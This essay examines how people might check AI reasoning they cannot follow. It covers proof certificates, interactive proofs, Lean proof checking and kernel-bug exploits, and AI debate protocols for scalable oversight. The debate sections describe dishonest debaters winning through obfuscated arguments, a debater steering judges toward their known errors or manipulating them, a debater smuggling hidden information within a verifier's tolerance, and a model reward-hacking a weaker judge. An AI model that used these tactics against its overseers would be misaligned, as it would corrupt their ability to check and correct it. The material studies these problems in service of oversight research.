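| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. An auditor that adopted the majority's view on every question would contradict itself. It could avoid this by following the majority only on the premises or only on the conclusion, but those two rules give opposite verdicts on the experiment.

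Carlsmith compares asking whose philosophy an AI should follow to asking whom it should be aligned with, and doesn't try to settle either question. An auditor could avoid taking sides by giving conditional verdicts, such as "the experiment is wrong if suffering matters equally in every species." All three members could check the reasoning, but the hospital would still have to decide what to do.

A commenter on Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023) suggested that there may be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. Dai agreed this was possible. Another commenter thought that having no right way would make metaphilosophy more urgent, because people would need to decide which approaches they endorse before delegating to agents smarter than themselves. If the right approach depended on a choice that people had yet to make, an AI could not find it just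 by being more intelligent.

### From arithmetic to ethics

Many practical questions combine matters of fact with matters that may depend on people. Carlsmith thinks different alien species would probably converge on similar ways of assessing whether a new technology is safe, because some ways of reasoning predict danger better than others. An auditor with unfamiliar methods might therefore correct an estimate that a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. But whether people should accept a given chance of disaster depends partly on their values. If the assessment must also establish that the system won't manipulate its users, it depends on the concept of manipulation.

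In decision theory, the study of rational choice, it is harder to tell whether there is a fact about whose method is right. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the person would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box receive $990,000 on average, and those who take both receive $11,000. Defenders of taking both accept these figures but reply that the contents are already fixed, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed one. Running the game many times would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether average winnings are the right test of a rational choice.

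| Domain | How far answers are independent of human methods | How far they may depend on human methods |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Almost entirely: a number is prime or it isn't, whoever does the calculation | Hardly at all, except in choosing which questions to ask |
| Forecasting | Largely: the event happens or it doesn't | In defining the event and choosing how to score forecasts |
| Safety assessment | Largely, for the probability of a given harm | In deciding which harms count, how much risk to accept and what counts as manipulation |
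| Decision theory | For what each choice would earn in a fully specified case | Possibly for what makes a choice rational, though realists would say there is a fact about this too |
| Ethics | For the relevant facts, and on a realist view for right and wrong as well | On Carlsmith's view, perhaps for how to extend moral concepts to new cases, with different people endorsing different extensions |

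## Can a proof or a counterexample let people check a reasoner they cannot follow?

People may not need to trust an auditor's method on a question of arithmetic. The auditor can search for the answer in any way, as long as it provides a certificate, an object that makes a claim easy to check regardless of the method that produced it.

In September 2026 Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, announced that he had factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number from a list of challenges that RSA Security published in 1991. At first he gave almost no details of his method. The explanation followed within a week. Lu had run a known algorithm for about 4,900 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics processor), according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). But nobody had to wait for the explanation before accepting the result, because anyone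 could check it by multiplying the two 130-digit factors. The method taught in school takes 130², or 16,900, single-digit multiplications, which a patient person could do in a few days and a computer does instantly.

It is less obvious how to certify that a number is prime, since there are no factors to point to. In 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short certificate too. Nobody knows of short certificates for many other claims that something does not exist, but computer scientists have found that a checker can sometimes confirm such claims by asking questions.

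### Asking questions at random

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan's *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989) describes how to check a single answer from a program that may contain bugs. The checker can run the program on the original input and on other inputs it chooses. It should almost always accept if the program is right on every input, and almost always report a bug if the answer being checked is wrong. It also has to do much less work than the program, so it can't solve the problem again itself.

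One example concerns two networks of points and lines, which count as the same if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. When a program reports that two large networks are the same, the checker can use further questions to extract the relabelling, which is a certificate. When it reports that they are different, there is no relabelling to extract, so the checker tosses a coin to choose one of the networks, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the result matches the first network. If the networks really differ, a correct program will always get this right. If they are the same, the shuffled copy gives no information about which network was chosen, and the program can only guess. Its chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million.

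Someone who cannot taste the difference between two wines could use the same method to test a friend who claims to. Each test checks only one claim. The program may be wrong about the next pair of networks, so the checker has to run a new test for that pair.

An interactive proof treats the untrusted program as a prover with unlimited computing power that can adapt false answers to the verifier's questions. The verifier has limited time and can use random numbers. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, and no prover may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, proved that the problems that have interactive proofs (IP) are exactly those that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes (PSPACE). These include deciding which player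 can force a win in many board games with a limited number of moves, even on boards so large that nobody could examine every line of play.

The proof of this result, IP = PSPACE, turns such a claim into a claim about a sum, which the verifier can check without adding up the terms. For example, the formula 2xy + x + y has four values when x and y are each 0 or 1, which are 0, 1, 1 and 4, and they add up to 6. Suppose the prover claims that they add up to 7.

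The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, as a formula in x. The true formula is 4x + 1, which gives 1 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1. Sending it would expose the lie, because 1 + 5 is 6, not the claimed 7. So the prover sends 5x + 1, which gives 1 and 6. The verifier now picks a random value of x, say 10. The prover's formula gives 51 there, but the original formula gives 10 when y = 0 and 31 when y = 1, a total of 41. The verifier would have missed the lie only if it had picked x = 0, the one point where the two formulas agree.

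With two variables, adding up the four values would be easier. With a hundred variables there are about 10³⁰ values, but the verifier needs only a hundred rounds, each of which removes one variable. If no variable has a power higher than three and the verifier picks at random from 10⁴⁰ numbers, the probability that it accepts a false claim is at most 300 in 10⁴⁰.

This guarantee holds even if the prover is dishonest and no one understands how it reasons. It assumes that the prover can't predict the verifier's random choices and that the verifier carries out its steps correctly. (Proposals for AI debate replace this verifier with a human judge, who may make mistakes.) Someone must also have turned the question into a precise claim about a calculation, which is often the hardest part.

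### Seventeen million lines

In November 2026 mathematicians had to decide whether to accept a proof that none of them could read. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked with the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Alpöge released a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) adds that even Alpöge did not yet understand all of the arguments.

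A proof in Lean is a formal expression built by fixed rules. People and AI systems can use any software to produce it. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the theorems it has already checked. The check is the same whether a step came from insight or trial and error.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Lean's kernel checks only whether the proof is valid, so it would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. People therefore have to read the statement and the definitions behind it, which are far shorter than the proof. For example, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. It states that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number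 s, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes 1 because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so the definition assigns an arbitrary value at 1, where the zeta function has none. A reader has to notice details like this and judge whether they are harmless.

One way to test a statement is to see what follows from it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, used the new theorem to derive other statements that mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. If the theorem's formal statement had been subtly too weak, these derivations would probably have failed.

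People must also check which axioms a proof uses. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a tiny bogus proof that got Lean's blue check marks. The proof used a function that extracts part of a text. Given a very large starting position, the function should return nothing, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Combining the two results gives a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. A one-line command that lists a proof's axioms exposes the trick, because the list includes an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler. Alpöge's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

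The kernel itself can be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. It exploited a bug in the kernel, and a colleague reduced it to a proof of False, a statement that no sound system can prove. According to an account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers posted a fix within an hour of the report. Another bug that month, which Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, also let a malicious program make the kernel accept any theorem (*Lean 4.32.1*, Lean Language Reference, 2026).

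Programmers have therefore written several independent kernels in different languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another. This works well against accidental mistakes, but a proof designed to deceive could exploit a different bug in each kernel. Kumar showed this was possible with Lean's kernel and an outside checker called nanoda, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026).

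### Who vouched for the proof

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof on 21 November, one day after its release. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) Their statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces, addresses each of these weak points. Experts in number theory had vetted the formal statement. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two tools confirmed that the theorem matched the statement in Mathlib. Several checkers then accepted the export, which was an inert file that could not run malicious code. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that set theory is sound. (They have to assume something of this kind, since a system cannot in general prove its own soundness.)

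This still requires trust, but a mistake would now have to get past either the experts who read the statement or every checker at once. Matching human referees is a lower bar than eliminating trust. *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (skybrian, 2026) quotes the Xena Project blogger, who took up Lean nine years ago after ceasing to trust many human mathematicians on technical details.

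On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions, written by Claude. The more readable one has about 300,000 lines and the compact one about 76,000. An ordinary computer can build the compact version in one or two hours, whereas the original took 21 hours on a powerful server, according to IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. Volunteers had cut only about 8% by deleting unused material. Sernau and Claude had to rewrite the proof and replace some of its arguments, and the checkers could then confirm that it still proved the same theorems. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, finished checking the compact version on 26 November.

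Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein has explained the main argument in 15 steps, and other people have produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that AI did much of the writing and that nobody had independently reviewed these accounts in full by the start of December. In HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says that the computer checks more strictly than he does, so a proof that passes will very probably satisfy him too, but that he still has to work to understand it.

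The case answers one worry behind the dilemma's third premise. Claude found the proof in weeks, and mathematicians verified it by rules they already accepted, even though the reasoning was too long and in places too unfamiliar for them to follow. The case does not show that the auditor needs different standards of proof, because with unlimited time, an auditor limited to those rules could also have found the proof.

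It also helped that the statement came first. An AI auditor that claims to have found a fault in a safety assessment might have to write its own formal description of the system. People would then need to check that the description fits the real system, which no kernel can do for them. A smaller version of this problem has already arisen in mathematics. In late November the company Axiom Math extended the proof to a wider family of functions by taking three published results as extra axioms. Root.cz reports that an independent check confirmed the proof uses exactly those three, but someone still had to verify that the axioms match the published theorems.

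### From wrong answers to wrong methods

Certificates work well for errors in applying a method. In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics. Several of its correct answers were first marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors. The calculations were well defined, so a wrong solution points to a slip in carrying one out, which physicists can correct without changing their view of how to do physics.

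A proof can also expose an error of method, if people agree on what the method is supposed to achieve. In the earlier example of twenty gene tests, one line of algebra shows that the procedure has a 64% chance of giving at least one false finding when none of the genes differs. This proof applies to every paper that uses the procedure.

Many methods have no such precise guarantee. For example, researchers often infer that a problem is hard because capable people have tried to solve it and failed. This inference is reasonable, but nobody claims that it always works.

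One case is HAWK, a candidate US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes how its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. If a scheme is designed so that an attack takes 2¹²⁸ steps, halving its key strength reduces that to 2⁶⁴, which makes the attack about 18 billion billion times faster. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication.

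The attack showed that HAWK was weaker than its designers had thought, but its implications for expert review are less clear. The reviewers may have made an error of application by overlooking something their usual techniques should have revealed. Or they may have made an error of method by treating two years without a successful human attack as good evidence of security, when AI systems can now attack too. The episode could even count as a success for review, since review is meant to find such attacks before anyone uses a scheme, and nobody had deployed HAWK.

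The 3SUM problem, a purer case, asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook algorithm takes about n² steps, and decades of work had produced only slight improvements. Computer scientists came to assume that no algorithm could lower the exponent. They made a similar assumption about the exponent of 3 for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. They then proved that many other problems are hard if these assumptions are true.

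Both assumptions are false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives algorithms with exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP, where the assumptions ruled out anything below 2 and 3. Claude discovered the central algorithm, which the authors then simplified and strengthened, and Claude also verified the main results in Lean. The improvement has no practical value as it stands. Ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM algorithm saves about 1% of the steps for a million numbers, and it would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers to be twice as fast.

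Fischer (2026) explains in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* that the proofs that relied on the assumptions remain correct but are no longer evidence that the other problems are hard. The weak step was inferring the assumptions from decades of failure to disprove them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success.

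The algorithm builds on techniques from 1981 and 1982 and did not require reasoning alien to people. By 17 November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, had found a different 3SUM algorithm that takes about five pages to explain. People could have found such an algorithm decades ago, which suggests that they missed it more because of where they looked than because the problem was hard.

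### How much one failure proves

Pierre de Fermat conjectured in the seventeenth century that every number of the form 2^(2ⁿ) + 1 is prime. The first five (3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537) are prime. In 1732 Leonhard Euler refuted the conjecture with one counterexample by showing that the next number, 4,294,967,297, is 641 × 6,700,417.

Fermat's conjecture also illustrates the method of generalising from a few cases. Euler's factors do not refute this method as they refute the conjecture, because people who generalise from examples expect to be wrong sometimes and need to know how often.

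Suppose two people judge an algorithm to be the best possible if experts have failed for decades to beat it, and both think this method is right 90% of the time. Then a counterexample shows that it was wrong in one more case. If the first person's confidence is equivalent to having seen the method succeed in 18 of 20 cases, it drops to 18 out of 21, or 86%. If the second person's is equivalent to only 1.8 successes in two cases, it drops to 60%. Both can be equally certain of the counterexample, but how far it should change their view of the method depends on how much other evidence they have.

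The two refutations of October 2026 should not count as independent failures, because both relied on the same algorithm. A third famous assumption in the field, about how quickly a computer can solve a certain kind of logical puzzle, survived. Failures also attract more attention than continued success, so a list of recent breakthroughs would exaggerate how often the method fails.

A fairer test would choose the cases in advance. Researchers might list a hundred conjectures that people believe mainly because attempts to refute them have failed, and give an AI the same budget to attack each one. If it refuted twelve, at least 12% of the list would be false. The true figure could be much higher, because the evidence for the other 88 would still be mainly failed attempts at refutation. Certificates can therefore establish a minimum failure rate for this way of judging conjectures, but they cannot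 establish a maximum without proofs of the surviving conjectures.

### Faults without certificates

People check a certificate by a standard they already accept, so it ordinarily cannot show them that the standard is wrong. If one of Lean's axioms were false but consistent with the others, the kernel would accept false theorems, and so would the independent checkers. Constructive mathematicians do not accept that every statement is either true or false, a principle that Lean derives using its axiom of choice. They can agree that the checkers worked perfectly and still not accept a theorem that depends on that principle.

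The exception is a standard that contradicts itself, as naive set theory did. A proof of False in Lean shows that something is wrong with Lean, because none of its users think False could be true. Even then, people have to work out whether the fault is in the code or in the logic it implements.

Other faults cannot be shown by a proof or counterexample that people could check. For example, an ethics committee may have given too much weight to its intuitions about pigs, or a risk assessment may have relied on the wrong historical comparison. The auditor can give reasons in both cases, but people then have to judge those reasons.

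Certificates are also much better at showing that something is wrong than at showing that nothing is wrong. The attack on HAWK shows that HAWK is weak, but no comparable certificate would show that a rival scheme is strong. Cryptographers can often prove that breaking a scheme would require solving a problem they believe is hard. That belief usually rests on people's failed attempts to solve the problem, as belief in the 3SUM assumption did.

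## Can debate work around the judge's own systematic errors?

When an auditor reports that an ethics committee gave its intuitions too much weight, people have to judge the auditor's reasons themselves, and they may not think of the best objections. A second AI system could look for those objections. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two systems, Alice and Bob, answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards the winner.

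Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point on which the debate ends, not compare every destination in the world. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, honesty is the best way to win, because a good opponent will expose anything else. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

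### Checking one number instead of a hundred

Another of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows how little the judge may have to do. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes from 1 to 100, when there are 25. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says 15 are in the first half and 11 in the second. The first figure is right, so Bob challenges the second, and Alice has to split that half too. After six such choices, she is left claiming that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and rules against her. If Alice had told the truth, every figure Bob challenged would have been right.

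The saving grows with the size of the problem. There are about 10³⁰ numbers with up to a hundred binary digits, but a debate about how many of them are prime would take only about a hundred rounds. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters and a suitable judge, debate can settle the same large class of problems as the interactive proofs described earlier. In a small experiment, they used a simple image classifier as the judge and let it see only six pixels of each handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debating programs chose the pixels.

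Debate seems to avoid the dilemma because it doesn't restrict how the debaters reason. Alice could count the primes by a method that nobody understands, and Bob could find her mistake by a different method. The judge only has to do some addition and test whether one number is prime. Similarly, an auditor that doesn't reason as people do could report a fault in human reasoning, a second system could challenge the report, and people could settle the remaining disagreement by methods they already use.

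But those methods have to be right. Suppose the judge calls a number composite if it is a multiple of 2, 3 or 5 (other than those numbers themselves) or if they remember it from the times tables (such as 49 or 77), and calls every other number above 1 prime. From 1 to 100, this method fails only for 91. Alice again claims 26 primes and Bob again leads her to 91, but this time the judge applies the faulty method perfectly, declares 91 prime, and Alice wins. Although the method is right for 99 of the 100 numbers, Alice can win this debate every time because she can choose to lie about the one it gets wrong.

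Bob could correct this particular judge by pointing out that 7 × 13 is 91. If the judge were wrong about how much weight an intuition deserves, Bob would have no comparable proof that the judge would accept. In what follows, 91 stands for a question of that kind.

### Letting Bob overwrite some answers

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) suggests how debate might tolerate these errors even if nobody knows where they are. Irving starts with a procedure, M, that asks a human, H, many questions and combines the answers. In his example, M asks H about each number from 1 to 100 and counts the primes. Asking H every question is usually impractical, so a debate works out what M would conclude while asking H only a few.

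This is safe only if M would reach a safe conclusion. If H is systematically wrong about something, M must ask other questions that get around the error, which Irving considers demanding. He therefore tries a more modest assumption, that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from some distribution μ, which specifies how often each question comes up. Here μ gives every number the same weight and ε is 1%. H is wrong only about 91, so the assumption is true.

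Irving then lets Bob, whose job is to refute Alice, choose a set of questions that makes up no more than a fraction ε of μ and replace H's answers to them with any answers he likes. In the example, Bob can change the answer for one number.

If Alice claims 26 primes, Bob changes the answer for 91, the count falls to 25, and she loses. But if she truthfully claims 25, Bob can leave H's answers alone, so the count is 26 and she loses again. She can still win by claiming more than 20 primes, because no single change would bring the count down that far. Irving's general result is that if the debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives errors in any fraction ε of the answers. False claims lose because Bob can correct all of H's mistakes, but true claims that depend on a few answers also lose.

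Bob has to choose his set before the debate, or he could change whichever answer turned out to matter. With realistic questions, the set would be far too large to write down, so Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob at the start, which he calls Cliff. Whenever the debate reaches a question for H, someone asks Cliff whether to reject H's answer, then resets him so that he can't adapt to what has happened since. Testing Cliff on questions drawn from μ also helps check that he keeps to the limit. If ε is 1%, he should reject at most about ten answers in a thousand, whereas a rejection rate of 5% would produce about fifty. One weakness, as Irving notes, is that Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance.

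### When every question falls in the bad 1%

A more serious problem is the choice of μ. Suppose a safety team answers 10,000 questions a year and gets 100 wrong, an error rate of 1%. All 100 are about whether some behaviour counts as manipulation. Now suppose a debate about whether to deploy an AI system depends on the team's answers to fifty questions. If these were a random sample of its usual questions, the team would have about a 61% chance of getting all fifty right. But if training has taught the debaters to steer every argument towards the 100 questions the team gets wrong, it will get all fifty wrong, even though its error rate on its usual questions is still 1%.

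Bob's power doesn't solve this problem, whichever distribution his limit applies to. If the limit applies to the team's usual work, the hundred questions make up 1% of that work, so Bob may overwrite all fifty answers. Alice then can't establish any claim that depends on them, true or false. If the limit applies to the questions asked in debates, Bob may overwrite only 1% of those, while the team is wrong about all of them. The assumption that H is wrong on at most 1% is then false, and Alice can win with a false claim.

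Irving recognises this difficulty and concludes that a low error rate on ordinary questions does not make debate safe. By watching trained debaters, developers can learn which questions come up in debates, but not how often people answer those questions correctly.

### Wei Dai's two objections

Wei Dai raised a similar worry in a comment on the post. Irving wanted an assumption about people that experiments could verify, but many of the questions have no source of true answers to compare with people's answers. Dai asked how anyone would then decide what ε should be.

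Irving suggested two ways to choose ε. In some cases, developers could get more accurate answers from larger teams with more expertise and time, and compare them with H's usual answers. This would give them some idea of ε if they also knew μ, which he admitted is hard. Otherwise, they could raise ε until the debates stopped making progress on the task, then lower it a little. He called this option not amazing, but expected developers would have to set many safety parameters this way.

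Neither answer deals with an error that all people share. A larger team would catch slips and gaps in knowledge, but if everyone on it had the same faulty view of manipulation, its considered answers would agree with H's hasty ones and ε would look small. Raising ε as far as the task allows shows how much protection is possible, which may be less than developers need. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that people make more mistakes when tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation can push their mistakes in a predictable direction. A debater who can manipulate the judge can therefore raise the error rate that the protocol assumes is fixed.

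Dai's second objection used an analogy in which H is replaced by an oracle that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about whether one particular program stops. Only a tiny fraction of all programs has any bearing on this one. Bob can overwrite the oracle's answers about all the relevant programs, leaving Alice with nothing beyond what she could have proved by herself. Dai asked whether Bob chooses his set of answers to overwrite after seeing the question. Irving's reply covered only how to set ε, but in his protocol the question comes before the snapshot of Bob, so Bob can choose with the question in mind.

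How far the analogy applies depends on how widely the evidence for a claim is spread. The claim that a drug works might rest on hundreds of measurements, and Bob could not overwrite enough of them to reverse it. Whether a medical experiment on pigs is acceptable might depend almost entirely on how much their suffering matters. If Bob can overwrite the answers to that question and its close variants, Irving's rule would prevent the judge's error from deciding the matter, but Alice couldn't establish whether the experiment is acceptable.

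### Flaws that neither debater can find

An honest Bob can lose even if the judge never makes a mistake. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the institute's research agenda, describes experiments at OpenAI in 2020 in which dishonest debaters won by using ambiguous language or "obfuscated arguments", which are arguments whose flaws are hard to locate.

RSA-260, the 260-digit number that Eric Lu factored in 2026, shows how this works. For 35 years, people knew that the number had two prime factors but nobody could find them. Suppose that during this time Alice had claimed that it was prime. She divides the candidates for its smaller factor into ten ranges and says that none of the ranges contains one. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so Bob knows that one of these ten statements is false, but he doesn't know which and has to guess. Alice then divides the range he picked into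 ten smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. The chance that Bob has picked the range containing the factor every time is one in a hundred after two rounds and one in a thousand after three. A judge who accepted the quick test could end this debate at once, but other questions may have no such test.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the debaters' roles so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now only estimates how likely each of these is to be true. Alice then chooses one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she gains more the further off he was. For the ten ranges, Bob could say that exactly one statement is false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she will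 probably pick a true statement, for which Bob's estimate was off by only ten percentage points. If she divides that range into ten, he can estimate 99% for each part and be off by only one point. Alice therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw neither of them can locate.

They prove that an honest Bob can do this with not much more computing power than Alice, as long as she divides each claim into only a few parts. An honest Alice can win too, but only with a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority finding would still hold if a tenth of all the studies turned out to be seriously flawed. Alice's argument about the ten ranges is not stable, since one false statement ruins it. Even if the number were prime, she could not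 use this argument to establish that, because the protocol could not distinguish it from a false argument of the same form. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as co-authors found and corrected the error.

Stable arguments resemble the ones that survive Irving's rule, because neither depends on a few delicate points. But the new protocol protects an honest debater only from an opponent's obscure arguments and not from the judge's mistakes, because its last round treats the human's answer as the truth. Irving hoped to combine it with his own rule, though he wasn't sure how much of his result would hold if the debaters had limited computing power. UK AISI has asked researchers to test the protocol with people.

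### How people judge in practice

Experiments show that people's answers to the final question depend partly on what they already believe about the AI, whereas everything so far has assumed that people follow some definite method. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants first said how likely they thought each answer was, and then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. They spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final probability. Half of them also received a list of suggestions from GPT-4 on how to check its answer.

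GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 73% with its suggestions and 74% without them, so both groups would have done at least as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer without any research. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

After their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although less so than when it was right. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding nothing justifies a small rise in confidence. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and research would expose a wrong answer one time in five. Finding nothing should then raise the probability to 79%. But one participant said they could have put their confidence at 100%, which treats a weak check as a strong one. A debate judge could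 make the same mistake about a claim the opponent failed to refute.

Recchia and colleagues tested the shortest form of debate in a preliminary experiment with 192 other people, half of whom saw one argument for each possible answer. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only talked to the model and 75% for the model alone. The study did not test a debate with several rounds.

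Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a well-known 2022 result in which people working with a language model beat both people and models working alone. On a test of factual knowledge, conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter than those that ended in a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Suppose someone knows the answers to a fifth of a set of two-option questions and guesses the rest. They will score 60% alone. If they instead defer to a model that is right on 75% of the questions they can't answer, they will score 80% without evaluating any arguments. Their advantage over the model alone disappears once the model can correctly answer every question they can.

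### Does debate change mistaken beliefs?

Two other experiments tested longer debates on people whose existing beliefs were likely to mislead them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each judged factual claims about the disease after questioning either two AI debaters or one AI consultant, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Across 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a consultant.

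Debate's advantage over consultation was smaller for sceptics, the people who most needed it. Participants with mainstream views were right 71.1% of the time after a debate and about 56% after a consultation. For sceptics the figures were 69.0% and 64.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. But sceptics improved as much as the others over the course of a debate, so the gap was smaller partly because they did better than the others after a consultation.

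*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people on less familiar subjects, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but did not improve with a consultant. Guessing would have scored 50%, so debate moved judges from below chance to somewhat above it. When small groups voted and gave more weight to confident members, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate with others before answering again gave no further benefit.

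Both studies show that debate can correct some mistaken beliefs. However, their consultants argued for the wrong answer far more often than a good AI system would. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with any such protocol than with a leading model that argued for the answer it thought was right. In both studies, the researchers also assigned the debaters' positions, whereas a dishonest debater could look for the false claims its judge was most likely to believe.

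Carro and colleagues also tried AI judges, instructing some of them to start from a false general belief. Among judges given a false belief, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%. The judges may partly have been following the instruction to hold the belief. The results still show that the same kind of debate can correct one judge's error and reinforce another's.

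A judge can reach the right verdict without finding the right fault. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) built *FindTheFlaws*, a collection of faulty solutions with the errors marked by experts, because most earlier experiments checked only whether judges rejected a bad solution. A judge who rejects a solution for a mistake it doesn't contain may also be persuaded by an equally bad objection to a good solution.

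Debaters can also influence people without causing a wrong verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a protocol in which one debater reports probabilities and the verifier tolerates small inaccuracies. The debater can adjust its reports within that tolerance to convey information about something else and still win. Each report conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. In an ordinary-language debate, an honest debater could similarly influence what the judge believes about other matters by choosing which true statements to make and in what order.

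### Training debaters against a flawed judge

Training gives debaters many chances to discover a judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker model judged its answer correct. The judge's approval kept rising, but accuracy eventually fell because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes. They then trained the same model to act as a critic as well, rewarding it for convincing the judge that an answer was wrong. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without it, and stayed close to that peak. Rewarding the model for answers that were actually correct, rather than judged correct, produced 77.3% accuracy.

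So debate reduced the damage from the judge's systematic errors even though nobody had listed those errors in advance. But it worked only after the researchers dealt with one error themselves. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limiting objections to 150 words fixed this, but also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated points.

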